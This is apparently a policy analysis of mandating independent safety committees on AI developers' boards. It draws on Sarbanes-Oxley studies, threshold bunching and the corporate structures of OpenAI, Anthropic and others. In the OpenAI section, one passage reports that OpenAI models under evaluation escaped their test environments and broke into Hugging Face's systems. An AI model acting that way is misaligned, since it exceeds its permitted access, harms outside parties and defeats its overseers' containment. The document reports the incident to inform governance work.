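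Cheap private capital can keep a company off the exchanges regardless of board rules, but it also makes those rules more likely to affect the decision to go public. A company that badly needs public investors will accept a costly rule to reach them, while one that could do about as well either way may stay private to avoid a small extra cost. Kamar and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why small companies responded most to the Act, since they gained so little from being public that a modest new cost could outweigh the benefit.

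### Audit costs and independent committees

Sarbanes-Oxley imposed many duties at about the same time, and studies of companies leaving public markets mostly measure their combined effect. The most expensive duty came from section 404, which requires managers to assess the company's internal controls each year and an outside auditor to check the assessment. A law requiring a safety committee could omit any similar requirement.

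Section 404 costs small companies a far larger share of their revenue than it costs large ones. A newspaper editorial that Kamar and colleagues quote put the cost at about 0.05 per cent of revenue for the average multibillion-dollar company and close to 3 per cent for small companies. At those rates, a company with $20 million in revenue would pay about $600,000, and OpenAI, with reported sales of $13 billion in 2025, would pay about $6.5 million.

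The timing of the exits that Leuz and colleagues studied suggests that section 404 caused many of them. In February 2004 the SEC postponed section 404's internal control requirements but gave companies no relief from the audit committee rule, and fewer companies went dark afterwards. Some of the companies in the sample were trading on the Pink Sheets before they went dark. The committee rule had never applied to them, so they can't have left to escape it.

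This explanation fits the small companies that Kamar and colleagues studied less well. They left in the year after the Act passed, but section 404 did not apply even to larger companies until late 2004 and still did not fully apply to small ones when the study appeared. The small companies may have left early to avoid a cost they expected. Other duties, including the independent committee, could also have contributed, and the study can't separate their effects from those of section 404.

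Leuz and colleagues found that companies with fewer independent directors were more likely to go dark both before and after the Act, so the committee rule did not create the pattern. Independent directors may have stopped insiders from taking companies dark, or insiders who wanted less oversight may have chosen weak boards. Neither explanation is evidence that companies left because independent directors cost too much.

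Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2007), as summarised by Kamar and colleagues, came closer to isolating the effect of board rules by comparing the share returns of companies that already had independent boards with those of companies that would have to change. The companies that had to change did worse if they were small and better if they were large. Investors apparently expected the new rules to improve large companies with weak boards, which is encouraging for a mandate aimed at large developers.

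Managers and controlling owners usually decide whether a company stays listed, and they may dislike a rule that other shareholders welcome. A safety committee could bother them more than an audit committee does. A frontier developer could easily afford to pay the committee's members, but a committee with the power to delay a model could cost the company months of sales and take an important decision away from its founders. Studies of accounting costs do not measure these burdens. Research on insiders who avoid scrutiny is a better guide, and it gives more reason to expect companies to leave public markets.

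*Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* studied foreign companies with American listings and found some evidence that the Act reduced their risk-taking, which is a different response from leaving public markets. Critics of the Act consider that a drawback. But if a developer with a safety committee stayed listed and took fewer risks with its models, that would be the intended result.

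### What carries over to AI developers

The companies that responded most clearly to the Act were very small. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is about 70,000 times the $18 million cut-off in Kamar's study. A frontier developer can afford directors, auditors and lawyers, so the direct costs that drove out small companies should not drive out Alphabet or Anthropic.

The developers that have already listed would also find it hard to leave. Taking Anthropic private would require a buyer to purchase all the shares the company sold for $93.5 billion in its public offering, plus many others. Going dark would not require a buyer, but would cut the company off from the exchange where it could most easily sell more shares. Rule 12h-6 applies only to foreign companies.

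Share prices would probably fall too. A 10 per cent drop at a company worth $1 trillion would cost its shareholders $100 billion, far more than they would pay for any committee. The 10 per cent figure comes from small and often distressed companies, so it is a poor forecast for a large developer, but even a 1 per cent drop would cost shareholders $10 billion.

Controlled companies are a possible exception. Musk holds about 85 per cent of the votes at SpaceX, so other shareholders could not outvote him if he wanted to delist. But he would bear much of the loss if the share price fell, so he would be unlikely to delist just to avoid a committee. A listed company could instead sell its AI business to private owners and keep its listing, an exit that none of these studies measures.

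The bigger risk is that a developer stays private. Large companies in the studies rarely left public markets, but few of them could have raised as much money privately. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 without a listing. A new rule could therefore sway its decision to list more easily than most large companies' decisions, so the studies' finding may not apply to it.

The 2026 listings provide some evidence that board and audit rules do not keep companies private. SpaceX and Anthropic both went public with Sarbanes-Oxley fully in force, so its audit and committee rules did not outweigh the benefits of listing for them. OpenAI said it might wait because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, and it did not mention board rules. But a safety committee that could delay a release would be a new burden, and a mandate limited to listed companies would reach Anthropic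 but let OpenAI avoid it by delaying its listing.

Exits from public markets would also do more harm under an AI law than they did under Sarbanes-Oxley. Kamar and colleagues point out that the exit of small companies would have been beneficial if those companies were prone to fraud, because the public would no longer have been buying their shares. But an AI developer can still release a dangerous model if it leaves the exchange or never joins it.

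A board mandate that applies only to listed companies could fail even if few companies avoided it. Research on going dark suggests that companies with weak boards are more likely to leave public markets. If only one of ten AI developers stayed private to avoid independent directors, it might be the one that most needed them.

### How researchers could settle the question

Researchers could use existing records to separate the effect of the committee rule from the cost of section 404. In 2002 some listed companies already had fully independent audit committees, while others had to find new directors. Companies of the same size in both groups faced similar audit costs. If the second group left the exchanges much more often over the next three years, the committee rule was probably part of the reason. If both groups left at the same rate, a board mandate on its own is unlikely to have driven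 many companies out.

Companies with weak boards were already more likely to leave public markets. Researchers would have to account for this, for example by comparing exits before and after the Act among companies with weak boards and among those without. Companies that traded over the counter would provide a further check, because they had to file reports but were never required to have an independent committee.

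Nobody can run a similar test on frontier developers, because there are only about ten of them and each has its own reasons for listing or waiting. The best evidence would be documents written while a company was deciding whether to list, such as OpenAI's board papers and the advice its bankers gave. These would show whether the board rules for listed companies affected the decision alongside market conditions, disclosure and control. Congress could ask for them before choosing a coverage test.

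It would also help to know what terms companies can get from private investors. If OpenAI can sell shares privately on almost the same terms as on an exchange, even a minor new duty might keep it private. If private investors demand a large discount, it would probably list and accept the committee. Anthropic sold shares to the public and to private buyers at the same time, so comparing the terms of those sales would be a good place to start, although some of the private buyers were also its suppliers and may have had other reasons to invest.

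## Smaller-company exemptions and what firms do near a threshold

After complaints about the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC and Congress exempted smaller companies from its most expensive requirement, a yearly audit of their internal controls by an outside auditor. Supporters of a size threshold say it spares companies that can't easily afford to comply and in which the public has little money invested. Critics say it gives companies a reason to stay small. The main threshold was $75 million of public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. A modest number of companies deliberately stayed below it, most of them in the first few years.

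### Which duties depend on size

Section 404(a) of the Act covers the managers' assessment, and section 404(b) covers the auditor's check of that assessment, known as attestation. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) reports that the agency repeatedly postponed section 404 for small companies between 2003 and 2009. Congress and the SEC then created three lasting exemptions from attestation.

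| Source | Companies excused from attestation | When the relief ends |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Public float below $75 million | When the float reaches $75 million |
| JOBS Act, 2012 | "Emerging growth companies", with annual revenue below $1.235 billion | Five years after listing, or earlier if revenue, borrowing or float passes a limit |
| SEC rule, 2020 | Annual revenue below $100 million and float below $700 million | When revenue or float passes its limit |

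Small companies have no comparable exemption from the independent audit committee requirement. When the SEC wrote the committee rule in 2003, it gave them until July 2005 to comply, at least nine months longer than other American companies. After that, the rule applied to ordinary listed companies of every size. A Nasdaq-listed drug start-up with twelve employees therefore needs independent directors on its audit committee, even though its auditor doesn't have to attest to its controls.

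The difference makes sense if attestation has high fixed costs, as the SEC concluded in 2020. GAO, the federal government's audit office, found that companies subject to attestation had compliance costs 19 per cent higher than exempt ones, but that smaller companies had higher costs relative to their size. An AI statute could likewise require a safety committee at every developer it covers and an expensive outside audit only at the larger ones.

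SEC staff reported in 2011 that attestation makes financial reporting more reliable for investors, and advised against widening the exemption. In 2020 the SEC acknowledged that low-revenue companies with attestation had to correct their accounts less often than those without it. It still exempted many low-revenue companies, partly because a company with few sales has less opportunity to record them wrongly. Similar reasoning doesn't apply to AI, because a laboratory's lack of sales doesn't indicate what its models can do.

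### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

The SEC now proposes to extend the relief to most public companies, so that only a "large accelerated filer" would need attestation. To become one, a company would need a public float of at least $2 billion, up from $700 million, and 60 months of reporting to the SEC, up from 12. According to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, the SEC estimates that about 81 per cent of reporting companies would fall outside that category, but that they account for only about 6.5 per cent of total public float.

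In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 and doubts that the wider programme will outlast the current administration. The proposal would amend the audit committee rule, perhaps only to remove a mention of "smaller reporting companies", a category the SEC would abolish, from a deadline that expired long ago. Anyone modelling an AI law on that rule should still check the final text.

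George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objects to how the agency measures the exemption's effect. Georgiev (2026) argues that securities law protects the investors in each company, so it isn't enough that the companies still covered make up most of the market's value. His objection is even stronger for AI, because a safety law could cover the developers that use 95 per cent of the industry's computing power and still miss the one whose model causes a disaster.

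### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX and Anthropic were both too large to list as emerging growth companies, because that status requires revenue below $1.235 billion in the last full fiscal year, which for both was 2025. Musk predicted in June 2025 that SpaceX would take in about $15.5 billion that year, more than twelve times the limit. Anthropic said its annualised sales rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August. If sales grew at a steady percentage rate, the company took in about $1.7 billion in those eight months alone.

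Under the current rules, both companies would probably need their first attestation with their annual reports for 2027, after a year of reporting. The SEC's proposal would postpone it to the reports for 2031, so two of the largest companies ever to go public would get relief that Congress designed for small companies. Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) describes the change as a five-year on-ramp for every new public company, whatever its float.

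Georgiev's existing examples of the same mismatch include GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric. It has a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, and its auditor already attests to its controls. It would no longer need that attestation because it has reported under its own name for less than five years.

An AI law that exempts young companies could have the same loophole. If SpaceX spun off its AI business into a new company, that company could claim the exemption while running the same models with the same staff. A statute could prevent this by basing the exemption on the age of the business instead of the age of the corporation.

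### How bunching reveals avoidance

Economists look for avoidance by counting the companies on either side of a threshold. Without a rule at $75 million, the number of companies should change smoothly as float rises. If companies avoid the rule, there will be more than expected just below the line and fewer than expected just above it. Economists call the excess below the line "bunching." The figures below are invented.

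| Public float | Companies expected without a rule | Companies observed |
|---|---:|---:|
| $65–70 million | 50 | 50 |
| $70–75 million | 48 | 60 |
| $75–80 million | 46 | 37 |
| $80–85 million | 44 | 41 |
| $85–90 million | 42 | 42 |

There are twelve more companies just below $75 million than there would be without the rule, and twelve fewer between $75 million and $85 million. Researchers can't observe how many companies would be in each range without the rule, so they estimate it from companies further from the threshold or from years before the rule existed.

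The number of companies that bunch below the threshold doesn't directly measure the cost of the rule. Suppose the rule costs each company $1 million, and keeping its float below the threshold costs between $500,000 and $2 million, depending on the company. Only companies that can do so for less than $1 million will. If both costs were ten times higher, the same twelve companies would bunch. A small number can therefore mean that the rule costs little or that avoiding it costs a lot.

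### What companies did at $75 million

Dharmapala (2022), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected float figures from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. He found no bunching at $75 million before Sarbanes-Oxley and a statistically significant but fairly modest amount afterwards, nearly all of it between 2003 and 2009. He concludes that his results cast some doubt on claims that the rules are very burdensome, though he accepts that bunching alone can't measure their cost.

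The falling cost of crossing the line helps explain the timing. In the early years, a company below $75 million could put off complying with all of section 404, while later it was exempt only from the attestation. Audit regulators also issued a less demanding standard in 2007, and SEC staff found that compliance costs fell significantly afterwards. Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which should have had the opposite effect by making it more valuable to stay below the line.

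Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, examined the years of postponement and found that some companies kept their float under $75 million to stay below the threshold. According to the paper's abstract, these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and released more bad news. Bad news lowers the share price and therefore the float.

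Some of these methods hurt the company more than others. Buying back shares may be harmless, but a company that turns down a good investment to avoid an audit rule loses money that doesn't appear in its compliance budget. Borrowing instead of selling shares also keeps float down. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) warns that this is unlikely to be free, because small companies already tend to have more debt and a higher risk of bankruptcy.

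*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses the same threshold to estimate how the rule affected companies that had to comply. American companies below $75 million could delay complying with section 404, and foreign companies below $700 million could delay the auditor's part, so similar companies faced different rules. Iliev found that section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms. This is good evidence for an exemption from section 404, but it doesn't show that an independent committee costs too much, because listed companies on both sides of the threshold needed one.

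### Exemptions and the decision to list

*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates the cost of regulation from bunching, using a model of how companies weigh the expense of a rule against the expense of avoiding it. The study uses three thresholds, and companies bunched at all of them. Besides the $75 million threshold, a summary for the Cato Institute describes one at $25 million, below which companies could disclose less, and one at $700 million, above which a newly listed company loses its emerging growth relief.

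The estimated total cost of disclosure and governance rules is 4.1 per cent of market value for the median public company. This estimate depends on the model's account of how expensive it is to manage float, which Dharmapala says nobody can observe. The percentage also can't be scaled up to an AI developer. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, it would imply a cost of about $51 billion, far more than a company could plausibly spend on accountants, lawyers and directors to comply with these rules.

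The study also found that regulatory costs affect private companies' decisions to list more than public companies' decisions to delist. That fits the concern that a listing-based mandate would keep OpenAI private. But rising regulatory costs explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

The JOBS Act provides a test in the other direction because it made listing easier for emerging growth companies. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015) estimated that, after allowing for market conditions, the Act led to 21 more listings a year, an increase of 25 per cent. The market was strong at the time, so the estimate depends on how well they separated the Act's effect from the market's. Biotechnology and drug companies, which have much to lose if competitors see their plans, responded most. They made heavy use of the Act's confidential review of draft filings, so privacy before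 listing may have mattered more to them than lighter rules afterwards.

### How easily a developer could stay below each line

Public float would be a poor measure for an AI law. A private developer's shares have no market price from which to calculate it, and a listed developer can lower its float by leaving more shares with its founders. Float makes sense in securities law because it approximates how much money outside investors have at stake.

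Revenue is harder to hold down because a company loses profit on every sale it turns away. Suppose a safety committee and its advisers cost $5 million a year, and each extra dollar of sales brings in 50 cents of profit. A developer could then gain by turning away up to $10 million of sales to stay below California's $500 million threshold, so only companies whose revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million would have a reason to do so. If the founders would pay $100 million a year to avoid directors who could delay a release, the range would extend to $700 million.

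Fast growth also makes avoidance temporary. A developer whose sales double every year passes from $450 million to $500 million in about eight weeks. Michael Ewens makes the same point about float in a Columbia Business School article: "You’re going to cross that threshold eventually." The greater danger with a revenue test is that developers will change the timing of sales. A developer could sign a large contract in January instead of December and stay outside a calendar-year test for another year at almost no cost.

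A developer can keep its spending below a threshold more easily than its revenue, because it can cut a marginal project or reclassify the cost of shared data centres. But a laboratory competing at the frontier can't spend much less without falling behind. A company close to the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would be more tempted to avoid it than one spending $20 billion.

Training compute is probably the easiest measure to keep just below a threshold. A developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, a tenth fewer. Scaling laws suggest that the model's prediction error would rise by less than 1 per cent, so users might never notice. The developer could then recover the difference with better data or more compute at run time. A leading developer that planned 10^27 operations would sacrifice more, because it would have to cut nine-tenths of the run.

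Joining two measures with "or" instead of "and" would extend the mandate to laboratories without revenue. It would also make avoidance harder, because a developer would have to stay below both thresholds, not just the easier one.

### Phase-ins, look-back periods and indexing

A phase-in gives a company time to comply after it crosses a threshold, and it works best when the date is firm. The SEC's repeated postponements from 2003 to 2009 gave small companies a reason to wait another year, and those still below $75 million in 2010 received a permanent exemption. Repeatedly postponing an AI law's committee rule for smaller developers would give them the same reason to wait.

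The SEC currently measures a company's float on one day, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. A company with 50 million shares in outsiders' hands would have a float of $74.5 million at $1.49 a share and $75.5 million at $1.51, so a two-cent difference in price that day could determine which side of the $75 million threshold it falls on. Companies told the SEC that this makes it hard to plan for the cost of attestation. According to Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026), the proposal would lengthen the look-back period by using the average price over ten trading days and requiring a company to pass the test in two consecutive years.

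Averages make a test harder to manipulate, but waiting for two years of results would suit AI badly because a developer can go from its first product to the frontier in that time. A better test would cover developers quickly and release them slowly, as with the three-year exit period suggested for a compute test. The SEC's current filer rules have a mild version of this, since a company enters the accelerated category when its float reaches $75 million and leaves only when its float drops below $60 million.

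Congress indexed the emerging growth revenue limit to inflation, so it has risen from $1 billion to $1.235 billion. The $75 million threshold has not changed since 2002, so inflation has gradually brought companies that are smaller in real terms above it. In November 2026 the SEC raised the size thresholds in its definitions of a small investment company and a small investment adviser for the first time in nearly 30 years, and arranged to adjust them for inflation every ten years.

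As computing gets cheaper, AI developers can do more training before they reach a fixed spending threshold, and indexing the threshold to consumer prices would let them do still more. At 3 per cent inflation, a $1 billion threshold would rise to about $1.13 billion after four years. On the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, the computing that $1 billion buys today would by then cost about $270 million. Legislators who want the threshold to keep covering the same amount of training should index it to the price of computing. Consumer prices are a reasonable index for a revenue threshold, because that threshold is meant to show what a company can afford.

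### Looking for bunching among AI developers

Few AI developers publish any of the data researchers would need to study how they respond to thresholds. Researchers would need the training compute of every large run, including abandoned runs and those for models kept in-house, to look for a cluster just below 10^26 operations that wasn't there before the laws took effect. They would also need monthly spending and revenue figures, to see whether the timing of payments or contracts shifts near the test date, and records of how each developer divides its computing costs between training and serving customers.

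Even complete data might not reveal avoidance, because there are so few developers. Suppose each of ten developers has a one-in-ten chance of landing just below a threshold for ordinary business reasons. Three or more would land there about 7 per cent of the time, so most researchers would not count three as evidence of avoidance. It would take four to make the pattern convincing. Dharmapala found only a modest effect even with more than twenty years of company reports.

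Counting models instead of companies would give a larger sample, but a developer that trains six similar models has made only one decision about the threshold. Some models would also cluster for reasons unrelated to the threshold, such as a shared chip budget or a common design.

A regulator overseeing ten companies can ask them for their reasons instead of inferring their motives from a distribution. It could require any developer planning a training run above half the compute threshold to report confidentially the run's planned size, its final size and the reason for any difference. A company that cut its run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations would have to explain the cut, and officials could compare the explanation with its engineers' planning documents.

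## Which board a statute would bind in nonprofit, benefit-corporation and subsidiary structures

A statute can cover the right company and still put the duty on the wrong board. OpenAI has two boards, one at a nonprofit and one at the business the nonprofit controls, and its safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. Anthropic has one board, but an outside trust elects most of its members. Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of larger companies whose directors also oversee other businesses, such as search engines or rockets. A statute that required a committee of "the developer's board" without defining that term would leave all of these companies some room to choose the board.

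### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a single board. A nonprofit can't sell shares, and by 2019 OpenAI wanted more money for computing than donors were likely to give, so it set up a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, to take money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept control through a company that acted as general partner, the partner that manages the business.

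OpenAI described the partnership as "capped-profit". Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The cap mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, so it did little to restrain everyday commercial decisions. OpenAI later moved the business into a limited liability company (LLC), still under the nonprofit.

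Partnerships and LLCs don't need boards. Delaware law puts a corporation under the direction of a board unless its charter provides otherwise. A general partner runs a limited partnership, and members run an LLC unless their agreement appoints managers. The members can set up a body called a board, but its powers come from their agreement, which can also remove most of the duties of loyalty and care that corporate directors owe. If a law in 2020 had required a safety committee on the board of the entity that trained GPT-3, OpenAI could have replied that the entity was a partnership and had no board.

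OpenAI's nonprofit board had power over the business but struggled to use it. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman as chief executive. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. A statute can guarantee that a committee exists, but protecting its members from that kind of pressure would be harder.

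In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the two organisations. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan, says it would have left a philanthropic nonprofit with no explicit connection to AI safety. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 it turned the LLC into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests.

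The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new corporation, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received 27 per cent, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The conversion also ended the profit cap.

### What the attorneys general required

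Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Both agreed not to object to OpenAI's conversion in return for commitments set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025).

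Under these terms, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation, through Class N shares. The Safety and Security Committee stays at the nonprofit, where it oversees how OpenAI and its controlled affiliates develop and deploy models. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. A parent's committee normally has no direct authority over a subsidiary's managers, so the memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

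The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the public benefit corporation, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee that handles audit and risk belongs to the corporation and consists only of independent directors.

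A law that copied section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley would fit this arrangement badly. Section 301 requires every committee member to be a director of the listed company, which after a public offering would presumably be the public benefit corporation. OpenAI's existing safety committee would not meet that requirement, and Kolter couldn't join the new one without breaking the agreement. OpenAI could fill the new committee with people who sit on both boards, because the SEC's audit committee rule lets a director of a company and its affiliate count as independent if nothing else disqualifies them. The law might therefore require OpenAI to add a second committee that is less independent than its existing one.

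### How the arrangement has worked

Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since emerged. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports Kolter's testimony, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. Kolter is describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed or for how long.

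The coalition also found that every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter sat on the corporation's board. It saw no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The nonprofit could demand such staff, because the memorandum requires the corporation to supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs and lets the nonprofit's board decide if the two disagree.

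The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to fulfill its promise to have a second director who served only the nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He would satisfy Delaware's version of the promise if he stayed off the corporation's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", which might mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025.

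The hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models had been escaping their test environments for weeks, and Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Because the attack came during testing and one of the two models was unreleased, a power to halt releases would not have been enough by itself. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

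OpenAI's structure could also change again. The nonprofit's board may give up its Class N shares, and with them its control of the company. California's attorney general would get at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agreed to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto. A statute that named the nonprofit as the responsible body might therefore bind a charity that no longer controlled the company.

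### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its early years and has no parent company. Its registration statement describes five classes of shares, two of which determine who controls the company.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one Class T share, which elects four of the company's seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which serves a purpose rather than particular people. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. At first it chose one of five directors, and the proportion it chose grew with time and fundraising.

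The seven founders own one Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can replace the directors who could. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

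Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board. KSL also says that the trust's power over the board, not the founders' votes, makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic uses the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

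A rule that binds the company's own board would work well for Anthropic, because that board supervises the models and most of its members answer to people without a stake in the profits. A rule that binds whoever controls Anthropic would cause confusion. The trust controls most board seats but has no board of its own. Founder LLC controls most other votes, but all its members are founders, so a safety committee drawn from them would have no independent members.

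### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models. Alphabet, the listed parent, owns Google, which has been an LLC since 2017. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising, YouTube, cloud computing and self-driving cars, so management could easily start a training run without asking them.

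xAI's position in SpaceX is similar, and SpaceX's AI work now extends beyond xAI. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, for $60 billion, according to Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*. If xAI and Cursor trained models separately, a law that looked at each subsidiary alone might require two committees, or none if neither passed the threshold.

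The White House accord also left unclear which board it meant, because Google and xAI both signed it and promised only a committee of "the board."

The case for binding the parent's board is that the parent sets the laboratory's budget and can replace its managers. If the subsidiary has a board, it often consists of the group's own executives, and even an independent committee there would depend on a parent that could dissolve it or move the work elsewhere. The case against is that the parent's directors may learn about a dangerous model only from management's summary.

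A statute could reduce that problem by borrowing from OpenAI's terms. It could put the committee at the parent but let the committee's chair attend the laboratory's management meetings and see the same safety documents as the laboratory's managers, much as Kolter can at OpenAI. The committee would also need to speak to the laboratory's safety staff without the parent's executives present. These rights would impose little burden, and they matter more at Alphabet or SpaceX than at a company that only develops AI.

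### California's Nonprofit Integrity Act

A legislature can require a board committee at an organisation with no shareholders, as California did in the Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004. California passed the Act two years after Sarbanes-Oxley, which did not cover most charities. The Act applies to charities that must file reports with the state's attorney general and have gross revenue of at least $2 million in a fiscal year, excluding government grants and contracts that come with their own accounting requirements. These charities must have an independent audit and, if they are corporations, an audit committee.

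The charity's board appoints the audit committee. No member may be on the charity's staff, be paid more by the charity than directors are paid for board service, or have a material financial interest in an organisation that does business with the charity. Unlike under Sarbanes-Oxley, not every member has to be a director. The committee also has less power than one under Sarbanes-Oxley, because it recommends an auditor to the board instead of appointing one.

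The Act probably reaches OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In the 2025 memorandum, California treats the nonprofit as an out-of-state charity doing business or holding assets in California, which puts it under the state's supervision. The remaining question is whether its revenue meets the Act's threshold. Its tax filing for 2022 reported only about $45,000 in revenue, far below the threshold, although it controlled the company that released ChatGPT that year.

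The nonprofit very likely passes the test now. It has since become one of the richest in the world, and Not For Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A rise in the value of unsold shares would not normally count as revenue, but the charity needs cash for its grants, and $50 million in the bank at 4 per cent interest would earn $2 million a year.

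Even so, the Act concerns the charity's accounts, so it would not put anyone in charge of model safety, and it doesn't extend to the for-profit corporation underneath. The term "public benefit corporation" is confusing here because California also uses it for a type of charity, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's Delaware public benefit corporations are businesses. The committee requirement applies only to corporations, so it would not cover Anthropic's trust even if California considered the trust charitable.

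An AI statute could still borrow from the Act. Letting non-directors join the committee would make it easier to find members who understand advanced models, but they should have the same access to information and the same legal duties as the directors on it.

### Three ways to name the board

Drafters could bind the entity that trains the model, the ultimate parent of its corporate group, or whoever controls deployment. The table applies each of these three rules literally to four laboratories. Companies publish little about which subsidiary does what, so some entries are uncertain.

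| Laboratory | Entity that trains | Ultimate parent | Whoever controls deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The public benefit corporation or an LLC below it | OpenAI Foundation | The corporation, subject to the nonprofit committee's approval |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, unless the trust or Founder LLC counts as a parent | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | A Google subsidiary, perhaps without an independent board | Alphabet | Google or Alphabet |
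| xAI | xAI or another SpaceX subsidiary | SpaceX | SpaceX or xAI |

Binding the ultimate parent's board works best for these four, provided that the statute defines a parent carefully. The definition should exclude individuals, because otherwise xAI's parent might be Musk, who has no board. It should also not require majority ownership, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the public benefit corporation but holds only about a quarter of its shares, slightly less than Microsoft. California's SB 53 avoids that requirement by counting anyone who directly or indirectly controls a developer.

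Deployment is a poor basis for the duty. Safe Superintelligence, which intends to release nothing before its final product, would have no responsible board until that release. Several companies may also offer the same model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so Microsoft's directors could be responsible for training they had no power to stop.

### Moving the training elsewhere

Suppose a listed corporation has trained models using more than 10^26 operations and has an independent safety committee. Its founders tire of the committee and transfer the researchers and chips to a new LLC, which the corporation wholly owns and the chief executive alone manages.

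If the statute binds the entity that trains the models, the corporation's committee no longer has a duty, and the LLC has no board on which to form a new committee. For listed LLCs, the SEC's audit committee rule uses the managing member's board, which doesn't help here because the manager is a person. The statute would have to apply to the first entity up the chain of ownership that has a board. If the statute binds the ultimate parent, the corporation's committee remains responsible. A rule binding the entity that deploys the models would work only if the corporation, not the new LLC, kept selling them.

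A joint venture is harder to cover. Suppose the corporation and a cloud company each own half of the new LLC and appoint half its managers. Neither controls it, so under most definitions it has no parent. The venture pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and gives each owner a copy. Each owner then adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Both finished models have used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but no company has performed 10^26 itself. Adding up affiliates' compute wouldn't change that, because the three companies aren't affiliates.

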